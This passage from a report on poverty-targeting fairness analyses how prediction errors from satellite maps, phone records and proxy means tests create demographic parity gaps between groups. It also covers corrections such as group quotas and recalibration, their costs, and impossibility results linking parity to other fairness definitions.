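The programme instead ranks people by predicted consumption and selects those below a cut-off c. If a group's predictions are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, the programme selects a share Φ((c − m)/s) of that group. It sets c so that the two groups' shares average 30%.

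| | Group averages | Standard deviation within groups | Share of poorer group | Share of richer group | Parity gaps, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True consumption | −0.5 and +0.5 | 1 | 46% | 14% | – |
| Within-group blurring | −0.5 and +0.5 | 0.6 | 54% | 6% | +8 and −8 |
| Between-group blurring | −0.15 and +0.15 | 0.6 | 39% | 21% | −8 and +8 |

Within-group blurring makes the predictions cluster around the correct group averages. The cut-off is −0.44, close to the middle of the poorer group but 1.56 standard deviations below the average of the richer one. As a result, few of the richer group's poor members are predicted to fall below it. Between-group blurring makes the predicted groups overlap more than the real ones do, and some of the poorer group's places go to the richer group.

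Under a quota, whether a method over-targets or under-targets a group depends only on the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the within-group standard deviation. The true ratio is 1. Within-group blurring raises it to 1.67, which over-targets the poorer group, and between-group blurring lowers it to 0.5, which under-targets that group. A model that shrank both the distance and the standard deviation to 0.6 would keep the ratio at 1 and over-target neither group, although its predictions would be too high for the poor and too low for the rich.

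A programme can over-target a poorer group even if the model overestimates that group's consumption. This happens, for example, when the predicted averages are −0.4 for the poorer group and +0.4 for the richer one, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The programme then selects 51% of the poorer group, 4 percentage points too many.

The two errors affect poor people differently, even though the gaps are the same size. If the correlation between predicted and true log consumption is 0.6 inside each group, the programme reaches 76% of poor people in the poorer group and 24% in the richer one with within-group blurring, and 60% and 58% with between-group blurring. With between-group blurring, a poor person has almost the same chance of being reached in either group, and the poorer group's shortfall appears because the programme gives extra places to non-poor members of the richer group.

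If the programme had no quota and selected everyone predicted to be below the true poverty line, within-group blurring would cause it to under-target both groups, the richer by 10 percentage points and the poorer by 2 or 3.

### Satellite maps in ten countries

Aiken and colleagues found evidence of both errors in their 2023 study of satellite maps in Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States. They had survey figures on the wealth of between 1,128 and 63,356 small regions per country, such as villages, urban neighbourhoods or municipalities. The wealth measure was an asset index in eight countries, estimated consumption in India and income in the United States. They converted satellite images of each region into 4,000 numbers that describe visual patterns. They then fitted a regression to 75% of the regions and predicted the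 wealth of the other 25%, repeating this with 100 random splits.

The maps ranked regions well across whole countries, with rank correlations between predicted and measured wealth of 0.71–0.83. The correlations were lower among urban regions alone (0.51–0.74) and among rural regions alone (0.40–0.82). A simulated programme aimed at the poorest 20% of regions in a country correctly identified 54–71% of them, compared with 46–65% when the programme was limited to urban regions.

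Much of the national accuracy came from distinguishing urban from rural regions. The researchers used the same images to predict only whether a region was urban, then ranked regions by that prediction. In Honduras, this ranking correlated with wealth at 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the model trained on wealth. In the United States, where wealth has little to do with living in a city, the figures were 0.24 and 0.71.

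Rural regions were poorer on average in all ten countries. The table compares the rural share of the poorest 20% of regions in the surveys with that of the regions selected using satellite predictions.

| | Correlation of wealth with being urban | Rural share, survey | Rural share, satellite | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 0.77 | 97.4% | 92.4% | −4.9 |
| Colombia | 0.72 | 88.9% | 84.7% | −4.2 |
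| Honduras | 0.75 | 99.7% | 96.3% | −3.5 |
| Kenya | 0.60 | 90.9% | 87.6% | −3.3 |
| Nigeria | 0.58 | 93.1% | 90.7% | −2.4 |
| Mexico | 0.51 | 90.2% | 88.5% | −1.7 |
| Indonesia | 0.72 | 97.8% | 96.5% | −1.3 |
| India | 0.30 | 99.97% | 99.3% | −0.7 |
| United States | 0.28 | 50.0% | 52.1% | +2.1 |
| Philippines | 0.53 | 90.3% | 93.6% | +3.3 |

In eight countries, the maps gave rural areas a share of places that was 1 to 5 percentage points too small, as between-group blurring would. In the Philippines and the United States, the rural share was 2 to 3 points too large, as would happen with within-group blurring. These figures are errors in the rural share of beneficiaries, and they count regions, not people. The corresponding parity gaps are smaller, ranging from −2.8 points for rural Colombia to about +1 for the rural Philippines and the rural United States.

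The same differences are much larger in proportion to the urban share. In the Philippines, urban regions should have had 9.7% of the places and got 6.4%, about a third less. In Peru, they should have had 2.6% and got 7.6%, nearly three times as much.

To separate the causes, the researchers built a noised-wealth baseline by adding random noise to the true wealth figures, so that the mean squared error matched that of the satellite predictions. Random noise leaves group averages unchanged but widens the spread within each group, which reduces the ratio that determines the gap. In the two-group example, noise with the same mean squared error as the within-group blurring model (0.64) raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.28. The programme would then select 43% of the poorer group and 17% of the richer one, gaps of −3 and +3 points.

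Random error of this kind always under-targets the poorer group. In the Philippines and the United States, the noise reduced the rural share while the satellite maps increased it, so random error cannot explain the rural surplus there. In many of the other eight countries, the maps reduced the rural share by less than the noise did. The researchers suggest that random error and an error favouring rural areas were both present and partly cancelled out.

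Their test of the causes is less convincing. They checked whether rural areas got more places in random splits where predicted wealth followed predicted urbanisation more closely. The correlation was 0.47 in the United States and 0.19 in the Philippines, but between −0.11 and +0.12 in the other countries, and with 100 splits anything below about 0.2 could be chance. The correlation between wealth and urbanisation also does not reliably predict whether rural areas gain or lose places. It is weaker in India and Mexico than in the Philippines, yet rural areas lost places under the maps in both.

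### Newer and more accurate maps

Satellite models have improved since 2023, but a single national accuracy figure still doesn't show which group a model will favour. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) reports models that explained 85–87% of the variation in wealth between small areas in Malawi, and 63% with one model for all of Africa. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of 75% for neighbourhoods in 38 African countries, but its predictions misclassified 20% of neighbourhoods below a poverty line as above it, and 13% of those above the line as below it.

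In the two-group example, a model that explained 75% of the variation and estimated both group averages correctly would select 49% of the poorer group and 11% of the richer one. The gap would shrink from 8 points to about 3, but the richer group would still lose a fifth of its places.

A 2026 study of Sri Lanka, *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, found the same weakness inside towns. The model's rank correlation with an asset index was 0.76 among rural divisions and 0.52 among urban ones. All 1,925 divisions that the researchers labelled as poor for training were rural, so the model had no examples of poor urban divisions to learn from. The researchers note that Sri Lanka's towns may still have poverty that the asset index doesn't capture.

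### Leaving group identity out of the model

The Togo evaluation found no "fairness through unawareness", meaning that withholding group membership from the model did not prevent these gaps. One reason is that other data can reveal the group. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) gives the example of names, from which an algorithm can often infer gender or ethnicity. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) mentions location, which proxy means tests often include. In the ten-country study, the images alone were enough to identify urban regions with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.99.

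Researchers use the term "redundant encodings" when other variables carry the same information as group membership. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), on a child welfare model, warns against relying on a check that group membership has no statistically significant effect in the model. That test measures what membership adds once the other variables are included, so a variable that stands in for the group can hide the influence of membership.

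Omitting group membership can also create a gap when the remaining data are a poor guide to membership. Suppose the only trait in the two-group example is a housing quality score, which has a correlation of 0.6 with log consumption within each group. Average housing quality differs between the groups by half a standard deviation, while consumption differs by a full one, perhaps because solid houses are cheap where the poorer group lives.

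A regression on housing and group membership estimates each group's average consumption correctly, and the programme selects 54% of the poorer group and 6% of the other. A regression on housing alone underestimates the difference between the groups, and the programme selects 39% and 21%. These are the same selection rates that the two kinds of blurring produce. Removing group membership therefore changes the poorer group's gap from +8 points to −8, and the share of all poor people the programme reaches falls from 64% to 59%. With housing alone, the gap would disappear only if housing quality differed between the groups by as much as consumption does.

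Removing the sensitive attribute also had unpredictable effects in tests on real decisions. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) covers four policy settings. Removal reduced disparities somewhat in school crowdfunding and in predicting student outcomes, but did not eliminate them. It made no difference in housing safety, and it made the models for inmates' mental health slightly less fair on average. None of the four is an aid programme, and the disparities measured were not demographic parity gaps, but the same statistical problem applies.

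### Selecting whole areas when groups live apart

Geographic targeting is an extreme case of within-group blurring because it gives everyone in an area the same score, regardless of differences between neighbours. It therefore favours any group concentrated in the poorest areas.

Suppose a district has ten villages of 100 people each, and an aid programme has 300 places. Three villages have 65 poor people each and the other seven have 15 each, which makes 300 poor people in all. Group C has 300 members, of whom 270 live in the three poor villages. Group D has 700, of whom 30 live there. To isolate the effect of location, suppose also that the two groups are equally poor within any one village.

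| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People | 300 | 700 |
| Poor people | 180 | 120 |
| Poverty rate | 60% | 17.1% |
| Selected people | 270 | 30 |
| Share selected | 90% | 4.3% |
| Parity gap, in points | +30 | −12.9 |

A perfect map would select the three poor villages and produce these gaps. If both groups were spread evenly over the ten villages, each would have a poverty rate and a selection rate of 30%, and the gaps would be zero. The gaps come from where people live, and this is probably also true of the gaps between Nigeria's language groups in the study by Smythe and Blumenstock.

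The very poorest people are especially hard to reach by targeting aid by area if they are scattered. In Nigeria, 8.2% of households were extremely poor, and they lived throughout the country.

There is weak evidence that imperfect maps add errors for groups that live in enclaves. In Sri Lanka, the researchers measured how far each division's wealth differed from the average of its eight nearest neighbours. The prediction error was 10.8% higher in the third of divisions that differed most than in the third that differed least. One possible cause is that satellite features change gradually over the landscape and phone data cover whole areas around a mast, so both can obscure a poor pocket. However, the correlation between this difference and the error was only 0.08 across all divisions, and the measure also counts rich pockets among poor neighbours.

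A group that lives mainly in one region also depends on how well the model works there. When the same researchers withheld each province in turn from training, the model found 94% of the poorest quarter of divisions in the Western Province but 46% in the Northern Province.

### What scarcity changes

The examples so far assume places for 30% of people, but many programmes are much smaller. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, argue that scarcity makes accurate ranking more unequal. They compare two groups whose average risk differs by Δ, each with a standard deviation of 1. A score ranks people with accuracy ρ, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect ranking, and an agency helps everyone whose score is above a cut-off t. When t is high, the ratio D between the groups' selection rates grows approximately in proportion to

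exp(t × ρ × Δ)

When there are fewer places, t is higher. Because t is multiplied by ρ, a gain in accuracy then raises the ratio more.

The researchers tested this on simulated data, on US cancer records, and on 583 families in contact with a Toronto child welfare agency. In the cancer data, they imagined giving priority to the patients with the highest risk of dying, as predicted by a model that did not include race. With places for 75% of patients, the model selected 83% of Black patients and 74% of White patients, a ratio of 1.1. With places for 5%, it selected 8.8% and 4.5%, a ratio of 2. The Toronto ratio rose to almost 3, but that figure is based on about 29 families.

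The ratio in this research compares selection rates without comparing need, so it is not a parity gap. In the cancer data, 10.7% of the Black patients and 5.5% of the White patients had died of breast cancer within five years, which is also a ratio of about 2. With places for 5% of patients, Black patients got 21.7% of the places and accounted for 21.7% of the deaths, so the parity gap measured by share of beneficiaries is zero at the point where the ratio is highest.

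When the theory is applied to aid, accuracy also has the opposite effect. In the two-group example with places for 5% of people, a perfect ranking would select 9.0% of the poorer group and 1.0% of the richer one, a ratio of about 9 and a parity gap of zero. With an accuracy of 0.6, the theory's noisy score would select 7.8% and 2.2%. The ratio would fall below 4, but the poorer group would be under-targeted by 1.2 percentage points. An aid agency that aimed for a low ratio would move places away from the people who need them most.

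When an aid programme is small, selection rates are low for every group, so a gap in percentage points can look harmless. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) simulates a housing programme for people in homeless shelters that puts families before single adults. With housing for 5% of shelter residents, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other people would get a place. The gap is about one percentage point, but refugees would be 26% more likely to get a place.

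The same happens to parity gaps. The table shows the effect of within-group blurring at smaller quotas. For each quota, the number of people counted as poor equals the number of places.

| Places, as a share of the population | Richer group: share truly poor | Richer group: share selected | Parity gap, in points | Places lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13.7% | 5.9% | −7.8 | 57% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 0.6% | −2.1 | 78% |
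| 5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | −0.8 | 84% |

As the programme shrinks, the richer group's gap falls below one point, but the group loses more than four-fifths of the places its poorest members should have had. Between-group blurring, by contrast, makes the poorer group lose about 17% of its places at a quota of 30% and about 18% at 5%, so the relative loss hardly changes with programme size. When a programme covers only a small part of the population, an evaluator should therefore report the gap in the relative form used for Nigeria as well as in points.

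## Ways to correct a gap and what they cost

A programme can close a parity gap without improving its predictions by giving each group its own quota. In the imaginary district with 300 places and 300 poor people, Group A has 200 places for 180 poor people, and Group B has 100 places for 120. If the programme ranks each group separately and selects the 180 people it predicts are poorest in Group A and the 120 in Group B, 20 places move from A to B and both gaps become zero.

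### Group quotas and cut-offs

Separate quotas set a stricter cut-off for Group A and a looser one for Group B. If 9 of the 20 people who lose their places are poor, and 7 of the 20 who gain places are, the aid reaches two fewer poor people.

| | One cut-off | Separate quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: places | 200 | 180 |
| Group A: poor people reached, of 180 | 110 (61%) | 101 (56%) |
| Group B: places | 100 | 120 |
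| Group B: poor people reached, of 120 | 50 (42%) | 57 (47.5%) |
| Parity gaps, in points | +5 and −3.3 | 0 and 0 |
| District: poor people reached, of 300 | 160 | 158 |

The correction brings recall in the two groups closer together, but two fewer poor people in the district receive payments. The number of poor people paid would have risen if more than 9 of the 20 people added had been poor. In general, moving places to the under-targeted group reaches more poor people when those next in line there are more likely to be poor than the last people selected in the over-targeted group.

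Whether correcting a gap reaches more poor people depends on why the gap arose. If a model correctly estimates everyone's chance of being poor in both groups, and the programme ranks people by that chance, swapping people on and off the list can't raise the expected number of poor people reached, because everyone on the list is at least as likely to be poor as anyone off it. In the two-group example with 30% of people poor, swaps between groups can't raise that number under within-group blurring, where the model gets the group averages right but misses differences inside the groups. A person at the cut-off then has a 43% chance of being poor in either group. Swaps can raise it under between-group blurring, where the model underestimates the difference between the groups, because a person at the cut-off has a 54% chance of being poor in the poorer group and 22% in the richer one.

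| Poor people reached | Poorer group | Richer group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-group blurring, one cut-off | 76% | 24% | 64% |
| Between-group blurring, one cut-off | 60% | 58% | 59% |
| Either model, with quotas equal to the poverty rates | 68% | 43% | 63% |

Quotas give the same result with both models because they depend only on how people are ranked within each group, and the two models rank people equally well. Compared with a single cut-off, quotas lower recall by about 1 percentage point in one case and raise it by about 4 in the other.

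Unlike a single cut-off, quotas require the programme to know which group each person belongs to and each group's poverty rate. If a survey put Group B's poverty rate at 17% instead of 20%, the quota would be 102, and an audit based on the same survey would show no gap.

Closing the gap for a large group can also leave gaps inside it. In Group B, households headed by women contained 60 poor people but got 20 places. Even if they got all 20 extra places, their gap would only shrink from −20 to −10 points. A programme could set a quota for every combination of traits, but five yes-or-no traits make 32 combinations. The 4,171 households in the Togo audit would average about 130 per combination, too few to measure a poverty rate to within several points.

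Some programmes instead give every community the same quota, which is standard demographic parity applied to places. Aiken and colleagues compared targeting methods in Bangladesh, then repeated the test to find the poorest 21% of households within each neighbourhood. Every method became less accurate because differences between neighbourhoods no longer helped identify poor households, but the proxy means test was still the most accurate and community meetings the least.

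A programme could also close Group A's gap by dropping 20 recipients without replacing them, which would help no one. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) proposes a rule that excludes such corrections. The rule selects the fairest allocation from the Pareto frontier, the set of allocations in which no group can gain without another losing.

### Shifting the predictions

Mean recalibration changes the predictions and keeps one cut-off for everybody. The analyst adds a constant to each group's predictions so that their average matches the average in the survey:

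corrected prediction = prediction + (group's surveyed average − group's predicted average)

Recalibration produces one set of predictions that can serve programmes of any size, whereas group quotas must be reset for each programme. But matching the averages does not ensure parity. In the between-group blurring example, recalibration corrects the predicted group averages but still leaves too little variation within each group. The result is the within-group blurring model. The poorer group's gap goes from −8 points to +8, while the share of poor people reached rises from 59% to 64%.

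To remove the gap as well, the analyst would have to stretch the predictions within each group until their spread also matched the survey. In this example, that would select the same people as group quotas would.

### Tests in ten countries

Aiken and colleagues tried both corrections on urban and rural regions in their ten-country study of satellite maps. They learned the group cut-offs and the constants from the training regions and applied them to the rest.

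When the researchers knew which regions were urban, group cut-offs removed the bias. In all ten countries, the 95% interval for the error in the rural share of aid places included zero. The test was easy because the researchers split each survey at random, so the two parts had nearly the same distribution of wealth. A government would usually have to take the shares from a survey several years old.

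Group cut-offs did not reduce the bias when the researchers predicted from the images which regions were urban. The researchers suggest that these predicted labels add little because they come from the same images as the wealth predictions. For example, a poor town neighbourhood that looks like a village from above may get both the wrong label and the wrong wealth estimate. Better urban and rural labels now exist for much of the world, but the researchers did not test whether they are good enough.

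Mean recalibration with known labels raised the rank correlation between predicted and true wealth by at most 0.02. It also gave rural regions more places in every country, because it widened the gap between the predicted averages of urban and rural regions. This usually moved the allocation closer to the correct one, since rural regions had too few places in most countries. But in the Philippines and the United States, where the maps already missed poor urban regions, recalibration could make the error worse, and in Mexico it created a rural surplus that the original predictions did not have. With predicted labels, recalibration brought no significant improvement in most countries.

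An evaluator needs to know the direction of the gap before choosing mean recalibration. Group cut-offs correct a gap in either direction if the labels and poverty rates are right.

### Separate models for each group

A programme can also fit separate models to urban and rural households, so that a trait such as owning a motorbike can have a different weight in each. This may help where a single model mostly learns the difference between town and country. In the ten-country study, the maps were generally less accurate within towns or within the countryside than across a whole country, and a simulated programme limited to rural regions found 38–73% of the poorest fifth. The study did not test separate models, so it shows that predictions within rural areas need to improve but not whether separate models would improve them.

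Fitting a separate model to each group does not close a gap by itself. In the two-group example, a regression fitted to each group would estimate both averages correctly, but its predictions would still vary less than true consumption. If the programme merged the predictions into one list, it would over-target the poorer group by 8 points, as the within-group blurring model does, so it would still need separate quotas.

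Using a separate model for each group also leaves each model with less data. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, its model gets about a tenth of the sample. *How to Harness the Power of Data and Inference*, a chapter of the World Bank's targeting book, lists infrequent surveys, small samples and sample design as the main limits on building formulas. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) simulates cash transfers in 34 countries. In its simulations, training on 80% of the data instead of all of it hardly changed the cost of reaching the poverty target, but training on a very small fraction raised the cost sharply.

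New formulas also change who gets aid within groups. The same World Bank book, *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, describes how Georgia updated its formula. Rural households made up 76.6% of those that became eligible and 71.7% of those that lost eligibility. The bigger change was between families of different sizes. Households without children made up 21.6% of the newly eligible and 78.5% of the newly ineligible. An audit that compared only urban and rural households would miss most of this movement.

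### Collecting more training data

If a model predicts badly for one group, one response is to survey more people from that group. Soman and colleagues simulated this with a 2018 survey of 4,595 Togolese households matched to phone records. They kept a quarter of the households for testing and treated the other 3,446 as a pool that a programme could interview in rounds. After each round they trained a model to predict consumption and used its performance to decide whom to interview next.

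Researchers compared five sampling strategies with random sampling and ran each 50 times. Two favoured households for which the model's predictions were uncertain. The other three favoured regions where the model had the lowest accuracy, the largest squared error, or the worst targeting errors.

None of the five strategies did appreciably better than random sampling. One raised precision by about 1% but lowered recall. The strategies that favoured badly served regions did not improve accuracy or squared error in the worst region, or reduce the sum of the absolute parity gaps.

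The test was weaker for parity gaps than for accuracy. Each household's weight was proportional to one minus its region's gap, so a household had a weight of 1.1 in a region with a gap of −10 points and 0.9 in a region with a gap of +10 points. Households in the under-targeted region were only 22% more likely to be chosen, which is close to random sampling. The strategies also drew on the same 3,446 households, so their training data became identical once they had used the whole pool. A survey that could keep adding households from one region might do better. The simulation also assumed that every interview cost the same, although remote households usually cost more to visit.

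More interviews are most likely to help a group that the training data barely cover, such as Sri Lanka's urban poor, who were missing from the labelled examples. Interviews help less if the traits in the model are only weakly related to the group's consumption.

Collecting more data looks like a cheap way to improve overall accuracy. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, training on 100% of the data instead of 90% cut the cost of the transfers by about 1%. If surveys 10% larger cut it by another 1%, the saving would be about $3 billion a year worldwide, while the interviews would cost tens of millions of dollars. The researchers did not report whether the gain was spread evenly across groups.

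### Reaching people without a score

These corrections all work only for people the programme can score. Suppose again that 30% of rural women are poor, that 33% own a phone, and that phone ownership is unrelated to poverty. To select 30% of all rural women, a phone-based programme would have to select 91% of those with phones, although only 30% of them are poor. The parity gap for rural women would be zero, but the two-thirds of poor rural women who have no phone would still get nothing.

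For such groups the programme has to widen its coverage, for example by registering people in person. This takes money from other uses, such as better predictions or more places. Recent research on this choice does not measure parity gaps, so it can only indicate what a correction might cost.

### Better predictions or more places

In their 2025 paper on finding the worst-off, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare the two uses of money with the prediction-access ratio:

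PAR = marginal value of expanding access / marginal value of better prediction

An agency should add places if the prediction-access ratio is larger than the ratio of the cost of adding places to the cost of improving predictions, and improve its predictions if it is smaller. The prediction-access ratio is very large when a programme is very small.

The 2026 study of Ethiopia by Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues applies the idea to survey data. A place in the programme costs $100 a year and a scorecard interview costs $13, both adjusted for local prices. The study starts from a programme that has interviewed 20% of households and can pay 5%. When the goal is to reach as many poor households as possible, an extra place helps far more than an extra interview but costs about eight times as much. The extra benefit offsets the extra cost, so the programme is already spending its money efficiently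 and should expand both as its budget grows.

The answer changes when the goal gives more weight to the poorest. The researchers then value a payment of size b to a household with consumption w at

((w + b)^(1−ρ) − w^(1−ρ))/(1 − ρ)

with ρ = 3, which makes a small payment worth eight times as much to a household with half the consumption. Under this goal, the programme should spend much of its early budget on interviews, because it matters more exactly whom it finds. When the researchers also let the size of the payment vary, the typical programme did better by making larger payments to fewer households. Under within-group blurring, though, a smaller programme takes away a larger share of a group's places.

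The choice of method can also depend on the cost of screening. In their 2025 working paper, Aiken and colleagues compared two programmes with budgets of about $5 million each.

| | Bangladesh | Togo |
|---|---|---|
| Households screened | 100,000 | 207,000 |
| Screening cost, proxy means test | $177,900 | $311,650 |
| Screening cost, phone records | $46,600 | $46,600 |
| Payment per household, proxy means test | $229 | $78 |
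| Payment per household, phone records | $236 | $82 |
| Gain as a share of perfect targeting, proxy means test | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| Gain as a share of perfect targeting, phone records | 45.1% | 68.1% |

The proxy means test was more accurate in both countries, but in Togo the phone method's savings outweighed the difference. The paper gives a screening cost of $4 per household for Togo, but the total in its table matches the $1.25 paid in Bangladesh. At $4, the proxy means test would cost about $880,000 and leave about $69 per household, strengthening the case for phone records. But the Togo data leave out households without usable phone records, which makes the phone method look better than it is.

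Whether a questionnaire is worth its cost depends mainly on the budget per household screened. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* simulates a much larger programme for Togo that aims to reduce extreme poverty to 1%. In that simulation, giving every household a questionnaire costs $16 million more than using satellite images alone but saves $272 million in transfers. The transfers come to roughly $750 per household screened, compared with $24 in the programme in the table.

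Targeting by location alone needs less data, but it raised the cost of reaching the 1% goal by 45% over the study's 34 countries. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) models an agency that can spend a fixed budget on aid or on learning people's welfare. In this model, targeting areas is more efficient than targeting individuals when budgets are small, data are expensive, average welfare is low, inequality is high and individual welfare is hard to predict. Protecting recipients' privacy hardly changes the comparison.

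Many aid programmes meet several of these conditions, but the model adds up welfare over the whole population and does not account for who lives in the chosen areas. An agency that chose areas to save money could produce gaps like those in the district of ten villages. To correct them, it would have to add quotas within the villages, which would require the individual data it had decided not to collect.

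## Conflicts with other definitions of fairness

Closing a parity gap changes who receives aid, but whether the new list is fairer depends on the definition of fairness. A programme with no parity gaps can still fail other well-known definitions. The four that matter most for aid are equal selection rates across groups, equal error rates across groups, reaching the same share of poor people in each group, and applying one cut-off to everyone.

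The table compares a zero gap with three of these rules in the two-group example. The groups are the same size, and 46% of one and 14% of the other are poor. There are places for 30% of people. Within each group, the model's predictions correlate at 0.6 with true log consumption.

| Rule | Share of poorer group selected | Share of richer group selected | Parity gaps, in points | Recall, poorer group | Recall, richer group | Recall, everyone |
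|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 54% | 6% | +8 and −8 | 76% | 24% | 64% |
| Zero parity gap | 46% | 14% | 0 and 0 | 68% | 43% | 63% |
| Equal recall (approximately) | 39% | 21% | −8 and +8 | 60% | 58% | 59% |
| Equal selection rates | 30% | 30% | −16 and +16 | 49% | 69% | 54% |

The table omits equal error rates because no pair of cut-offs achieves them here. When recall is about equal, the programme still selects about 21% of non-poor people in the poorer group and 15% in the richer one. With a perfect model, one cut-off would produce both zero gaps and equal error rates, and only equal selection rates would conflict with zero gaps.

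The order of the rows predates research on fairness in machine learning. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces these rules to the debate over school and job tests that followed the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1971 Thorndike proposed that the ratio of people selected to people qualified should be the same in every group. In the notation used for aid, this ratio is (TP + FP)/(TP + FN), so Thorndike divided the two numbers that the parity gap subtracts. Darlington showed in the same year that Thorndike's rule lies between two others. A rule based on one prediction line for all groups allows larger differences in scores between groups, and a rule that lets scores differ only because true ability differs allows smaller ones. He called Thorndike's rule a compromise and warned that it might satisfy nobody.

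### Equal selection rates

The argument for equal selection rates is that some differences between people should not affect how an institution treats them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of airport security, where everyone's bags are scanned although some passengers are more likely than others to carry forbidden items. Many people think this identical treatment is what makes the process fair. An aid programme applies similar reasoning when it gives every neighbourhood the same quota. The equal quota also avoids relying on a survey that may have measured some groups' poverty badly.

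Better predictions cannot remove the conflict between a zero gap in selection rates and accurate targeting. In the imaginary district, equal selection rates would give Group A 120 places for its 180 poor people and Group B 180 places for its 120. Even a perfect ranking would miss 60 poor people in Group A, an exclusion error of 20% across the district, and pay 60 non-poor people in Group B.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal rates across groups well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for them, but hard to justify for predicting crime. A similar distinction applies to aid. If a government owes everyone a payment but cannot yet afford it, equal rates are a reasonable way to ration it. But if the payment is meant for poor people, equal rates work against its purpose wherever poverty rates differ between groups.

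### Equal error rates

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains that equal error rates are appealing because a procedure should treat two people from different groups comparably if they turn out to be alike. The idea became prominent through COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as White people.

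The parity gap follows directly from a group's error rates. Let p be its poverty rate, f its false positive rate and e its exclusion error. Of N people, (1 − p)N are not poor and the programme selects a share f of them. Another pN are poor, and it misses a share e of those. Subtracting the poor people missed from the non-poor people selected, and dividing by N, gives

gap = (1 − p) × f − p × e

Suppose the programme in the imaginary district had a false positive rate of 15% and an exclusion error of 35% in both groups.

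- Group A (45% poor): 0.55 × 15% − 0.45 × 35% = −7.5 points
- Group B (20% poor): 0.80 × 15% − 0.20 × 35% = +5 points

Each group would get 150 places, although 60% of the poor belong to Group A. Yet a poor person would have a 65% chance of selection in either group.

The formula can also be written as gap = f − p(f + e), so when all groups share the same error rates, the gap falls in a straight line as the poverty rate rises. The gap is zero at p = f/(f + e), which here is the district's average poverty rate, 30%. When there are as many places as poor people, equal error rates always lead to under-targeting of groups that are poorer than average and over-targeting of richer ones. The line is steeper when the method is less accurate. Phone-based targeting in the nationwide Togo simulation had an exclusion error of 50% and a false positive rate of about 20%. If those rates applied to every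 group, the gap would be about −15 points for a group with a poverty rate of 50% and about +13 for one with a rate of 10%.

Zero gaps cause the opposite problem. Setting the formula to zero gives

f/e = p/(1 − p)

so the ratio of the two error rates has to equal the odds of being poor, which are 0.82 in Group A and 0.25 in Group B. Suppose the programme has zero gaps and reaches 55% of the poor in each group. Group A's 180 places go to 99 poor and 81 non-poor people, and Group B's 120 places go to 66 poor and 54 non-poor people. A non-poor person then has a 36.8% chance of receiving aid in Group A (81 of 220) and an 11.3% chance in Group B (54 of 480).

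The difference in false positive rates resembles the disparity in COMPAS, but the consequences differ. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a high false positive rate seems unfair to a group if the result is prison, but not if it is a useful service. Non-poor members of Group B are less likely to receive a payment that was not meant for them, which gives them weak grounds for complaint, much weaker than those of a poor person whom the programme misses. In aid, demanding equal error rates therefore mostly means demanding equal recall.

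### The impossibility results

Two papers from the COMPAS debate showed that such conflicts are unavoidable. Chouldechova used an equation that links a group's error rates to its precision and to how common the outcome is. In the terms used for aid,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

If precision is the same in two groups but p differs, the groups cannot have both the same recall and the same false positive rate. Among 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. COMPAS had about the same precision for both groups at the cut-offs in use, so its error rates had to differ between them. In the district, with zero gaps and 55% recall, precision is also 55%, and the equation gives the two groups' false positive rates of 36.8% and 11.3%.

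Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions.

- Calibration: if the model gives some members of a group a 30% chance of having a trait, 30% of them have it.
- People who have the trait receive the same average score in every group.
- People who do not have the trait receive the same average score in every group.

All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the trait is equally common in every group. A model can come close to satisfying all three only if it comes close to meeting one of these conditions.

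Neither theorem involves the parity gap. The closest one that does is in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, by Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024). Base rate tracking, which the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed, requires the difference between a group's average score and its true rate of the trait to be the same in every group. If the score is 1 for people whom a programme selects and 0 for everyone else, the average score is the selection rate and the difference is the parity gap. The theorem shows that groups can have equal gaps and equal error rates only if prediction is perfect or the true rates are equal. This follows from the formula above. If f and e are the same in two groups, equal gaps require p(f + e) to be the same too, so either f + e is zero or the poverty rates are equal.

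Stewart and colleagues add that the theorem also holds when the criterion uses ratios, as Thorndike's rule does. That version needs another exception. Under equal error rates, the ratio of the selection rate to the poverty rate is

(1 − e) + f × (1 − p)/p

and if f is zero, the poverty rate drops out. A programme that pays no non-poor people and reaches half of the poor in every group therefore has equal error rates and equal ratios, although it is far from perfect and the poverty rates differ. The district that paid 150 poor people without a mistake did exactly this. The exception matters for small programmes with precise methods, but most programmes include some non-poor people, and then the conflict returns.

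A well-calibrated model does not solve the problem either. In an example from Stewart and colleagues, three people in one group each have a score of two-thirds and three in another each have a score of one-third, and these scores match the true rates exactly. If this were an aid programme with three places for the three poor people, it would select everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, giving gaps of +33 and −33 points.

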